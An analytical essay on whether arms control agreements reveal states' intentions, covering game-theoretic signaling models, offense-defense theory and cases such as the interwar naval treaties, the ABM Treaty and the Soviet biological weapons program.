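Jervis's table suggests that arms control should work best when defense is strong and looks different from offense. Glaser defended this view in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. Anarchy is constant, but the appeal of cooperation and the amount of security a state can hope for both vary with these two conditions. A state with strong, recognizable defenses can safely give up offensive weapons, since it will survive if it has misjudged its rival. A greedy state has more use for those weapons and should be more reluctant to give them up.

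Glaser allowed for exceptions. Besides the reasons Jervis gave for a peaceful state to want offensive weapons, the threat of a counterattack can help deter an invasion. A state that keeps some tanks for that purpose is not necessarily planning to use them first.

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Evan Braden Montgomery, challenges the usual view by arguing that when defense has a large advantage, greedy states buy defenses too, because they also want to be safe and attack forces are a poor investment. Some of them need strong defenses before they can expand. Jervis cites an example from 1936, when, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said that the countries of Central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they realized that France could no longer enter German territory.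 An observer who saw only the fortifications could have concluded that Germany wanted to be left alone.

Montgomery also argued that a defense advantage makes small concessions uninformative. If an attack would probably fail, a greedy state loses little by giving up a few offensive weapons. Only a large concession could show that a state is peaceful, and a large concession may leave it exposed. If offense has the advantage, even a small concession is dangerous. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. A peaceful state that chooses defense is then reasonably safe, and its choice is informative because offense was a real alternative. Montgomery illustrated the argument with the Anglo-German naval race and with Soviet policy under Khrushchev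 and Gorbachev.

Glaser and Montgomery disagree partly because they asked different questions. Glaser was mainly interested in whether states will cooperate, and Montgomery in whether they can find out each other's motives. In Kydd's game, states that trust each other enough cooperate without learning anything about each other's motives.

### Changing the payoffs in Kydd's game

Two of the payoffs in Kydd's game should vary with the offense-defense balance. One is *L*, what a state loses when it holds back and the other side arms. The other is *g*, how much more a greedy state gains by arming against a neighbor that holds back than from mutual restraint. Jervis had already argued that cooperation is more likely when both are low. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, both equal 1.

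Consider a greedy state that poses as peaceful in the first round. With probability *t* the other side holds back, and the greedy state forgoes α*g* by not exploiting it. With probability 1 − *t* the other side arms, and the greedy state loses α*L*. If the pose works, the greedy state collects 1 + *g* in the second round, which happens with probability *t*. It will therefore drop the pose and arm at once if

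α ≥ *t*(1 + *g*) / (*tg* + (1 − *t*)*L*)

A security-seeking state that holds back in the first round gains α if the other side is peaceful and loses α*L* if it is greedy. Its expected reward in the second round is still 2*t*. It will take the risk if

α((1 − *t*)*L* − *t*) ≤ 2*t*

When the left side of the second condition is zero or negative, a security-seeking state will hold back at any stakes. When *L* and *g* are both 1, the two conditions match those in Kydd's original game. The other values in the table are invented to represent a strong offense and a strong defense. Trust is one third throughout. The last column gives the trust a security-seeking state would need in order to hold back if the two sides met only once and so could not learn from a signal.

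| Balance | *L* | *g* | Lowest α that separates | Highest α that separates | Trust needed without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offense advantage | 3 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 50% |
| Defense advantage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.00 | no limit | 17% |

With an offense advantage, signaling barely works. The stakes have to fall between 0.375 and 0.40, a range too narrow for any negotiator to target. When trust is below 30 percent, no level of stakes separates greedy states from security-seeking ones. At 10 percent trust, for instance, greedy states will pose as peaceful unless the stakes (α) are at least 0.103, but security-seeking states will refuse anything above 0.077. Kydd's conclusion that states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are holds for any positive level of trust if *g*, the gain from exploiting a trusting neighbor, is 1 or less. It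 can fail when *g* is much larger.

When defense has the advantage, a limit must be large to reveal a state's intent. The first act of restraint must put at risk twice as much as the states will risk later, which is Montgomery's point about large concessions. Greedy states will also accept a smaller limit, because they lose only 0.2α by posing as peaceful and expect to gain 0.4 from it in the second round.

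But peaceful states with strong defenses don't need the information. If they see a one-third chance that the other side is peaceful, they expect 0.53 from holding back in the second round and 0.33 from arming, so they hold back even if they learned nothing from the first round. The other side is greedy and exploits them two times in three, but they lose only 0.2 each time. Glaser's cooperation and Montgomery's uninformative signals can thus occur together. A strong defense reduces a state's need to know its rival's motives, but doesn't make those motives easier to infer from the limits that states are likely to accept.

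The calculation supports Glaser's argument somewhat more when trust is very low. When trust is below 17 percent, even well-defended states need some evidence before they will hold back. At 10 percent trust, the stakes that separate the types range from 0.60 to 2.50 with a defense advantage and from 0.20 to 0.25 with a neutral balance. The smallest concession that works is therefore about three times larger with a defense advantage, but negotiators can misjudge its size by much more.

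This advantage may disappear in practice, since a very large concession could include giving up the defenses that keep *L* low, such as border forts. The game doesn't capture this because *L* stays fixed regardless of the concession's size. The game also assumes that each side can see whether the other has armed. If weapons look alike, an observer may mistake restraint for arming, or the reverse, and the results in every row of the table are then too optimistic.

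Officials may disagree about *L* even for their own country. When American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Both groups were estimating how much the United States would lose by holding back while the Soviet Union went ahead, and their estimates were very different.

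Living comfortably with a rival whose intentions are unknown also becomes risky if technology changes. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defense to remain dominant and thought they could safely relax their military posture. Jervis notes that both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications if Germany had been content with what it had. It wasn't, so it put money and attention into finding a way out of the stalemate and developed the fast armored attack known as blitzkrieg. In the table's terms, a state that had needed only 17 percent trust would suddenly need 75 percent, and it would have learned little about its rival during its years of safety.

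A neutral offense-defense balance may make states' motives easier to read but leave the states themselves worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States were best off when defense had a large advantage, because attacks were difficult and deterring them took few resources. As the advantage shifted toward offense, their welfare first fell and then rose again. If that is right, states in the middle of the range may be much worse off than they would be if defense had a large advantage.

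### Limits on attack weapons compared with equal cuts

Arms control can limit either the number of weapons or the type. Suppose two neighbors each have 1,000 tanks and 1,000 anti-tank guns. If both cut everything in half, an invader would have 500 tanks against 500 guns, with roughly the same odds of success as before. A greedy state can accept this cut almost as readily as a peaceful one. If both give up their tanks and keep their guns, a greedy state loses its means of invasion, while a peaceful state loses mainly the ability to retake lost ground. Agreeing to give up tanks is therefore better evidence of peaceful intent than agreeing to halve both weapons.

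France and Germany before the Second World War come close to this example. French tanks could have stopped the German attack of 1940 if they had been used properly, so France had a defensive reason to own them. But Jervis points out that France would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany would have needed tanks even if France had none, because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. A verified ban on tanks would have done France very little harm and would have ruined the German plan.

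Equal cuts can help an attacker. A defender has to cover the whole border, while an attacker can choose where to concentrate, so shrinking both armies may leave gaps in the defense. Observers who treat any reduction as a sign of goodwill can therefore mistake a cut that helps an attacker for one that makes attack harder.

Numerical limits are informative when the numbers determine who can attack whom. In 1922, when Japan accepted its smaller fleet, the United States also agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, but refused to limit its defenses in Hawaii because they posed no threat to Japan. Japan could expect to defeat the American navy only near Japanese shores, and the Americans would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases to get there. A Japanese diplomat later summarized his country's principle as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

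At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible, so the American position looked to Japan like an attempt to keep that option open. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. The American position didn't prove that the United States planned to attack, and Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong.

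The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, was the most ambitious attempt to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. A committee of military experts proposed mobility as the test. It considered armaments that could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay, suitable only for defending a state's own territory. By this test, a fixed gun in a fort was defensive, unlike a tank.

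Delegations disagreed about most cases in between, often along national lines. The Germans argued that French forts were offensive, presumably because forts near a border can shelter troops preparing to cross it. They rejected the French argument that an army of short-service citizen soldiers was unsuited to conquest. The Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany to have tanks or military aircraft, so German support for banning them would have been weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a ban would have taken these weapons from Germany's rivals without requiring Germany to give up anything.

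The French foreign minister argued that the only way to tell whether arms were defensive was to examine the intentions of the country that had them. If so, arms limits could never reveal intentions, because governments would have to know them before deciding what to limit. But most delegations agreed on whether heavy mobile guns and heavy tanks were defensive, which would have been enough for a narrow treaty.

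In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the conference to eliminate all "the weapons which make possible a successful attack". American delegates argued that tanks and mobile heavy artillery had given the offense the advantage again, which made disarmament more urgent. Few others agreed, and Jervis suspects the Americans may not have believed it themselves. Germany, by then under Hitler, walked out that October, and the conference never produced a treaty.

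Jervis observes that treaties banning attack weapons are rare either because the weapons are hard to identify or because states are not always willing to guarantee each other's security. Both problems probably contributed to the failure in Geneva. A greedy state has a reason to prolong a technical argument about definitions, since it can then avoid a limit that would reveal its intentions, and it never has to refuse the limit openly. Observers therefore cannot easily tell whether a deadlock over definitions comes from technical difficulty or from unwillingness to accept limits.

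### Why the logic reverses for nuclear weapons

Delegates between the wars reasonably regarded weapons that threatened civilians as offensive. But under nuclear deterrence, when neither side can protect its cities, a force built to destroy the other side's cities is useful mainly for retaliation. A state could hardly threaten such a strike to win a minor dispute, because it would lose its own cities in return. The threatening forces are those that let a state escape retaliation by shooting down the enemy's missiles or destroying them before launch.

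The ABM Treaty of 1972 followed this reasoning and limited defenses. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the treaty banned nationwide missile defense, which left each superpower open to a devastating second strike if it attacked first. A companion agreement froze both sides' missile launchers at rough parity. Some American arms control advocates opposed interceptors around cities but accepted them around missile fields, where they would protect the ability to retaliate. Many analysts also found multiple warheads on a missile more worrying when they were aimed at separate targets (MIRVs), because one missile could then threaten several of the enemy's. Multiple warheads that all fell on one target helped a retaliatory strike get through city defenses.

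Signing a treaty that limits missile defenses could show that a state was not trying to escape retaliation, but that depends on whether the state thought it could build a defense that worked. A greedy government that expected its interceptors to fail would give up almost nothing by agreeing not to deploy them. It might even gain, if the treaty stopped a technically stronger rival from trying.

Critics of the ABM Treaty think something like this happened. NIPP (2021), an American policy institute, recalls that opponents of missile defense told the Senate that American restraint would end further Soviet missile deployments. According to General Nikolai Detinov, an important figure in Soviet arms control, the treaty instead let the Soviet Union concentrate its resources on a new generation of missiles with MIRVs. If he is right, signing the treaty was no evidence that Moscow had given up competing.

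It was not evidence of greed either. The United States had begun deploying its own MIRVs in 1970, and Cameron explains that successive American administrations kept expanding or modernizing their nuclear forces to reassure allies and win over domestic hawks. Both governments limited one technology while competing in another. The strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued about numbers while neglecting changes such as better accuracy, which made a disarming first strike more feasible. A treaty that covers only some of the ways to escape retaliation provides little evidence of whether its members are pursuing the others.

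Cameron also doubts that stable deterrence was the superpowers' main purpose. In his account, they used arms control to contain dangers to their joint dominance, including a possible West German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to newly independent states, and growing restlessness in both alliances. A greedy superpower could have wanted to contain these dangers as much as a security-seeking one, so signing for these reasons revealed little about which kind a superpower was.

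Land-based missiles made the problem harder because they could either destroy cities in retaliation or attack the other side's missiles first, and a cautious state might want a great many of them as insurance. Submarine-launched missiles were easier to interpret. In the 1970s they were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon for attacking other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

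If both superpowers relied on submarines, a limit on anti-submarine forces would therefore have been the one that revealed their intentions. A state that gave up these forces would be accepting that it could not escape retaliation. Jervis suggested that the United States might gain by giving them up, even though it would be less able to protect wartime shipping to Europe from Soviet submarines. Accepting that disadvantage would have made the gesture believable. One objection is that a peaceful navy also has good reasons to study submarine hunting, because it wants to keep shipping lanes open and has to know how vulnerable its own submarines are.

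The distinction also breaks down if governments believe they can fight a limited nuclear war. In the 1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted the United States to be able to strike selected targets without launching an all-out attack. Such forces could answer a limited Soviet strike, but they could also support an American attempt to change the status quo. Jervis thought the United States could reduce the danger by consistently describing limited nuclear war as madness, since neither side can safely start one unless it expects the other to accept the limits. But a greedy state could make the same declarations just as easily.

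### Whether anyone can measure the balance

All of these arguments assume that governments have some idea whether attack or defense has the advantage. The political scientist Jack Levy objected in the 1980s that scholars had defined the offense-defense balance in too many ways for it to help much in explaining war. Some meant the ease of taking territory, others the relative cost of weapons or the benefit of striking first, and attack can have the advantage by one of these measures but not by another.

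Jervis's article shows how hard it can be to judge whether offense or defense has the advantage. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defense, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank costing half a million dollars. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis gave up on a firm verdict about conventional weapons. A price comparison leaves out how many missiles miss, how many crews die firing them and what else protects the tanks.

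Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* challenges the belief that some inventions favor offense and others defense. It examines four developments since 1850 that should be easy cases for that theory: railroads, new artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Railroads give reason to question the belief because they carry an invading army to the border and also bring the defender's reserves to meet it. Russia chose a wider track gauge than its neighbors, which made an invasion of Russia harder to supply but also complicated any Russian attack on them.

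Stephen Biddle, another critic, argued that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Troops that disperse, take cover and coordinate their fire can survive on a battlefield that would destroy a less skillful army with the same equipment. If that is right, a treaty based on tank numbers leaves out much of what makes an army dangerous, and an observer would learn more from a rival's training and exercises.

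Offense-defense theory also faces a historical objection. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found that the frequency of war across broad periods ran counter to the theory's predictions. Rosato goes further, arguing that structural realism, which explains competition by anarchy itself, accounts for the security dilemma better than offense-defense theory does. Fearon's finding weakens the claim that an offense advantage causes wars more than it weakens the claim that such an advantage affects what a limit reveals, because a greedy state may give up a great deal by renouncing attack weapons even in a period with few wars.

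In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) replied that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance. They compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion to succeed, the ratio is three to one and defense has a clear advantage. This answers Levy's complaint by settling on one meaning. Military planners make similar estimates when they work out how large a force an operation needs.

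Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, took four indicators from that article and applied them to drones in the defense of Taiwan. The indicators are cost, the territory the attacker wants, whether each side uses its forces as well as it can, and how it employs them. The last covers much of what Biddle considered important. Cogan and Panda concluded that drones could strengthen Taiwan by wearing down an attacker and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine.

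The reply is convincing for two particular states fighting over a particular place. It gives less support to general claims that a whole era or type of weapon favors offense, and treaties usually have to be written in general terms. A ban on a certain class of drone might weaken Taiwan's defenses but hinder an attacker elsewhere, so signing it would mean different things in the two places.

Measuring the offense-defense balance by assuming that both sides use their forces well makes intentions harder to read. By that measure, defense had the advantage in 1914, so a state that refused to limit its attack forces would have looked greedy. But the armies of the time believed that offense had the advantage, so a frightened government would have refused too. To interpret a refusal, an observer needs to know what the other government thought its weapons could do, which even an accurate measure of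 the balance does not show.

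## When aggressive states sign, and when they refuse

A greedy state that refuses an arms limit may reveal its aggressive aims. If it signs, it loses only the military capability that the limit removes, which is sometimes none. Its choice depends on what it wanted the weapons for, how soon it meant to use them, and what it could gain from being trusted.

### Conditions that make restraint unattractive

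Five conditions give a greedy state reason to refuse to sign an arms control agreement, and reversing any of them makes signing more attractive. One concerns breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement and rebuilding the weapons it limits before others can respond.

| | A greedy state tends to refuse if | It tends to sign if |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Its plans need them | It can attack without them, or could not have built them soon anyway |
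| Timing | Its opportunity is passing | Its chances will improve |
| Cheating | Rivals would catch it early | It can cheat in secret |
| Breakout | Rebuilding would be slow | It could rebuild before rivals reacted |
| Being trusted | Trust would bring it little | Rivals would relax, and it could exploit that |

If the limit doesn't cover the weapons an aggressor needs, the other rows hardly matter, because the aggressor can sign without giving up anything it needs. The last row depends on what the rival could do to a state it distrusted. Yoder points out that a state has a reason to look harmless only if its rival could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt that state, such as by arming or forming an alliance. If the rival can do nothing, a greedy state does better to exaggerate its demands and bargain for more.

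The greediest states are often the easiest to identify. In models of reassurance, these states consistently prefer to pursue what they want at once, even if this provokes opposition and leaves them with less power later. Less greedy states are harder to identify if they would still attack under good conditions and are patient enough to wait for them.

A greedy state may also sign because the limit will hurt its rival more. Yoder concludes that signing an arms control agreement is credible evidence of a state's peaceful aims only if the agreement favors the other side. But such an agreement would also leave a peaceful state more exposed, so refusing one is weak evidence of greed.

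### Attacking now or waiting

Suppose a greedy state could seize something worth 10 today. If it signs an agreement and waits five years, its rival will relax, and the state could then seize something worth 25. To sign, it has to give up the attack today, but refusing would put the rival on guard and rule out the larger gain later.

The choice depends on the state's discount factor, which is the value today of a gain of 1 that arrives in a year. At a factor of 0.9, the later gain is worth 25 × 0.9⁵, or 14.8. That is more than 10, so the state signs. At 0.8, the later gain is worth 25 × 0.8⁵, or 8.2, so the state refuses. The two options are worth the same at a factor of about 0.83.

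Leaders have reasons to act soon, even if they never calculate a discount factor. They may fall from power, or the victim may find an ally. If the chance of losing the opportunity in these ways is one in five each year, that risk alone gives a discount factor of 0.8. A small difference in how secure a leader feels can therefore determine whether an aggressive state signs.

The other conditions can change the decision too. Here the discount factor is 0.9 throughout, and the state compares waiting with a gain of 10 today:

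| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | Signs |
| Breakout delays the attack by four more years | 9.7 | Refuses |
| The rival has an even chance of catching the cheating and blocking the attack | 7.4 | Refuses |
| The rival stays wary, so the later gain is only 15 | 8.9 | Refuses |

Impatience makes greedy states easier to expose, but it also makes peaceful states less willing to take risks. If both types in Kydd's game give the second round half its usual weight, and trust is one third, the stakes that separate them run from 0.33 to 1.00 instead of from 0.67 to 2.00. A limit with stakes of 0.5 would then expose greedy states that would otherwise have posed as peaceful. At stakes of 1.5, even peaceful states would refuse to sign.

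An observer who doesn't know how patient the other state is therefore can't be sure what its answer means. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, modeled an observer who is uncertain about both the other state's goals and its time horizon. Shorter horizons sometimes made signals more credible, because greedy states were less willing to make an immediate sacrifice to pose as peaceful. Under other conditions, shorter horizons led states to hedge, which made it harder for a peaceful state to prove itself. Haynes also found that uncertainty about both could allow cooperation under a wider range of conditions than uncertainty about goals alone.

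Haynes's historical example is Kaiser Wilhelm II. By this account, Wilhelm decided in 1890 to acquire colonies and build a fleet that could challenge Britain's, but his government hid these aims and stayed on good terms with Britain until 1897, when it began to pursue them openly. The timing is odd, because Britain was about to get stuck in the Boer War and Germany's chances would have improved if it had waited. Haynes attributes the change partly to the rise of the Social Democrats, which left Wilhelm needing quick successes abroad to satisfy his supporters at home (a fall in his discount factor, in terms of the example).

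This explanation holds only if Wilhelm wanted the same things all along. If his ambitions grew during the 1890s, his early restraint was sincere. Either way, the British could not have predicted his policy after 1897 from his earlier conduct.

### Rising powers

A state that is gaining power, whether through economic growth or a new technology such as AI, has a particular reason to behave well at first. While it is weak, stronger states can punish it or hold back its growth, but later they may not be able to. A declining state needs to learn the rising state's intentions early, while it can still act on them, but good behavior reveals the least about those intentions at that stage.

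Yoder uses China in the early 2000s as an example. China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers noted that even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated, because cooperating let its economy keep growing and avoided containment. The United States responded by hedging, competing with China to some extent without treating it as an enemy.

Uncooperative behavior can be just as hard to interpret. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open world market. The United States could still have wanted open trade as much as Britain did, since it benefited from the open market while Britain bore the costs of maintaining it. Britain therefore couldn't easily tell from American tariffs what the United States would do once it was the stronger of the two.

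Several models published in 2019 and 2020 describe ways a declining state can make a rising state's cooperation more informative. One is to reward cooperation less. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) found that limited containment reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation. In the example above, a greedy state waits because it expects to be left alone for five years. If its rival contains it moderately however it behaves, the later gain might fall from 25 to 15, and the greedy state would take 10 today. A rising state that keeps cooperating despite containment is therefore more likely to be peaceful. In Yoder's model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from a preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. But the policy also contains peaceful rising states, which did nothing to provoke it and may well take it as a sign of hostility.

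Another answer is to make early aggression more tempting. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, modeled a declining state that withdraws from a region and watches what the rising state does there. If withdrawal raised the gain available today from 10 to 16, a greedy state that valued waiting at 14.8 would take the gain now. Restraint in that region would then be better evidence of peaceful intent than restraint where a strong rival is still present.

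*The Uncertainty of Decline*, a dissertation on these two strategies, illustrates them with American withdrawal from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War and British withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on its neighbors after the American withdrawal, whereas the United States and Britain became friends after the British one. Withdrawal can therefore reveal another state's intentions, but it can also harm third countries, as it did Poland and Czechoslovakia.

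Schram and Yoder make a related argument in *Putting Yourself Out There*. In their model, the option of low-level conflict can help rivals avoid a larger one and make a rising state's assurances more credible, even though policymakers usually consider such conflict destabilizing.

Greedy states also find it harder to pose as peaceful when they don't know what their rival would regard as cooperative. Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* shows that such states have little reason to misrepresent themselves, so they pursue their real goals and reveal them. The paper uses the split between China and the Soviet Union as an example. The finding probably applies less to arms control, because a state asked to scrap its missiles knows that its rival would regard agreeing as cooperative.

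Yoder and Haynes conclude that reassurance is possible in theory even under the shifts in power that offensive realists consider the hardest case. The students at Purdue played a game without such shifts, so their behavior doesn't tell us whether real people would draw the right conclusions when power is shifting. A government would also need to know roughly how much containment, or how large a withdrawal, would tempt a greedy state without driving a peaceful one to arm.

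### Rosato's case that intentions stay hidden

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic politics nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its intentions, meaning its plans for threatening or using force. He says that only a few people know these plans, even in a democracy, and that they can lie about them. In a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato adds that knowing a state's goals would not be enough, because a state that seeks security may plan to achieve it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals.

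Rosato doubts that arms control does much to reveal a state's intentions. Great powers rarely make large cuts, because cuts could leave them vulnerable and suggest that they lack resolve. They also need a mix of weapons for their several missions, so they can't buy mainly defensive ones just to show that they are peaceful. Lying makes intentions even harder to judge, because aggressors do it and peaceful states may also pretend to be aggressive to deter others.

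*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015) contains a reply by Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, along with Rosato's response. Glaser and Kydd's wider work disputes that states must be confident about a rival's intentions before cooperating. As Yoder and Haynes summarize Glaser and Kydd's view, an uncertain state may run less risk by trying cooperation than by starting a cycle of hostility with a rival that might be peaceful.

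The two sides partly disagree about how much trust cooperation requires. Even with a strong offense, a security-seeking state in Kydd's game needed only 75 percent trust to hold back in a single meeting. Rosato may be right that great powers seldom get close to certainty, but they could cooperate with much less. Large arms cuts are also rare, but if states avoid them because they are dangerous, the few that occur may reveal a good deal about intent.

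The objection that intentions can change is harder to answer. Suppose a treaty raises an observer's trust that a state is peaceful to 90 percent, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a greedy government will replace a peaceful one, with no chance of the reverse. After ten years, trust should fall to 54 percent, or to 31 percent if the yearly chance is 10 percent. The observer has to keep looking for new evidence because the signature becomes weaker evidence of peaceful intentions each year.

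Unlike the signal, the limit itself can remain useful after a change of government. If a new government needs three years to rebuild the weapons its predecessor gave up, its rivals have up to three years to notice and respond. This delay protects them even from changes of intention that no signal could have predicted, provided that they notice the rebuilding and act.

### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935

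In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a surface fleet up to 35 percent the size of Britain's and a submarine force up to 45 percent, or up to parity in some circumstances. The Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany only a small fleet and no submarines. Hitler had publicly rejected the treaty's military restrictions three months earlier, and Germany launched its first new submarine three days before the agreement was signed. The agreement allowed a large expansion that Germany had already begun.

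Nearly every condition favored Germany signing the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement. Large warships take years to build, and Germany's surface fleet was still well below the agreement's ceiling when war began in 1939. Hitler's main ambitions were on land in Eastern Europe, where he needed an army and an air force, which the agreement didn't limit. Britain's trust was also valuable to him, because Britain had negotiated without France, and the agreement divided two countries that might have acted together against Germany. Germany could also cheat, and it later declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, although the ship displaced more than 41,000.

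Germany's signature revealed almost nothing about whether it was greedy. At most, it suggested that Hitler didn't plan to challenge the British fleet in the next few years. A security-seeking Germany would have signed just as readily, because it too would have gained ships and lost nothing. A refusal would have been alarming, but neither type had much reason to refuse. Britain still had practical reasons to sign that didn't depend on Hitler's good intentions. It was worried about Japan and preferred some limit on German shipbuilding to none.

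Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. By then the ceiling had begun to matter, because in January he had given priority to a plan for a much larger fleet. The renunciation was better evidence of his intentions than the signature had been, but it came six weeks after German troops occupied Prague, and the British had already learned far more from that.

Hitler approved the larger fleet two months before Britain guaranteed Poland's independence, so fear of the guarantee is a poor explanation for Germany's withdrawal. He justified withdrawing by accusing Britain of encircling Germany, and the recent guarantee might have led even a security-seeking state to want more ships and withdraw.

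### Japan and the naval treaties

Japan gave up more than Germany did, abandoning a program of new battleships and battlecruisers when it accepted the Washington ratio in 1922. Even so, an ambitious Japan had good reasons to sign. The navy took up about a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed Japan could not win a building race against the United States. The ratio favored the Americans, but it also limited a country that could have built many more ships than Japan.

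The signature alone was therefore modest evidence of peaceful intent, but Japan's other decisions that year strengthened it. Japan agreed to return the territory it held in Shandong to China, and it withdrew its troops from mainland Siberia. A greedy state would have found it harder to give up land it already occupied than to cancel ships it could barely afford.

The London treaty of 1930 settled the dispute over heavy cruisers. Japan accepted a ratio of 60 percent, but the United States agreed to delay building some of its cruisers, which would keep Japan near 70 percent until the treaty expired in 1936. Many Japanese naval officers were furious. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year. In September 1931 Japanese army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval.

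An American would have been right to take the 1930 signature as evidence that Hamaguchi's cabinet wanted to avoid a confrontation, but eighteen months later it was a poor guide to Japanese policy. Rosato has this kind of change in mind, though it happened more because the people who had signed lost control than because they changed their minds.

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. It walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936, after Britain and the United States refused it naval equality. The following year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. By then the limits covered ships that Japan expected to need if its expansion in China led to war with the United States. Its withdrawal was consistent with greed, but other governments had already seen it take Manchuria.

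A security-seeking Japan might also have refused to renew the treaties, since even American naval officers had thought that a 60 percent ratio would endanger Japan in its home waters. But the equality Japan demanded would have given it much more than safety. The United States had to defend two oceans, so an equal Japanese fleet would have been superior in the western Pacific. The demand suggests greed, but a very frightened government would also have wanted that margin.

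Even Japan's leaders may not have known which motive was stronger. Glaser suggested that a greedy state can come to believe its own excuses, and can exaggerate its insecurity because it doesn't see that its conquests have turned other countries against it. That seems to fit Japan in the late 1930s.

When Japan left the naval treaties, it also released the United States from them. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese naval planners could see that their position would soon get much worse, and Japan attacked in December 1941, before most of the new ships were ready. When an opportunity is closing, as in the example with a discount factor of 0.8, a greedy state has little to gain from waiting.

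### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections, which governments might have resisted for fear of exposing other secrets. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that was set up over the next two years and appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of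 Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

Since Soviet leaders could expect to go on making the weapons in secret, signing required them to give up very little. It also had some benefits, since relations with the United States were improving and the convention barred the Americans, who had already given up their own program in 1969, from restarting it. The signature therefore revealed almost nothing about Soviet intentions. This case supports the critics of arms control. According to the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), for a century Americans have expected other parties to keep their agreements, and the United States has repeatedly ended up worse off. The complaint fits this convention better than it fits treaties whose violations a rival can see.

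The secret program is evidence that Soviet leaders would break a promise when they expected to get away with it. It is weaker evidence that they wanted to expand, because a security-seeking state might have cheated out of fear that the other side was cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled believing that the Americans had a hidden program of their own. But a secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. The program makes more sense as preparation for fighting a war, though possibly one that Soviet leaders expected someone else to start.

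France refused to sign the convention in 1972, objecting that there was no way to verify compliance. It banned biological weapons under its own law that June but did not join the convention until 1984. The Soviet Union had signed in 1972, so an observer who treated signatures as evidence of peaceful intent would have trusted it more than France during those twelve years.

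## What a treaty and its inspections add to unilateral restraint

A state can limit its arms without a treaty, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. A treaty adds a public promise, usually a matching promise from the other side, and sometimes a right to send inspectors. A rival can learn something from each of these that it could not learn from restraint alone. But a promise is poor evidence of intent if nobody can check it, which was France's objection to the Biological Weapons Convention.

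### Four sources of information

Observers can learn about a state's intentions from its negotiating position, its signature and ratification, its willingness to accept inspection, and its compliance. These signals can conflict. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once but violated it, and resisted intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War.

Negotiating positions are the weakest evidence, because a government can propose terms that it expects the other side to reject. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe on its own territory, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave Washington with the moral high ground. In 1984, while the American government was drafting a chemical weapons treaty, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors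 to have free access to every military and government-owned site. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies replied that Washington should not propose what it could not accept.

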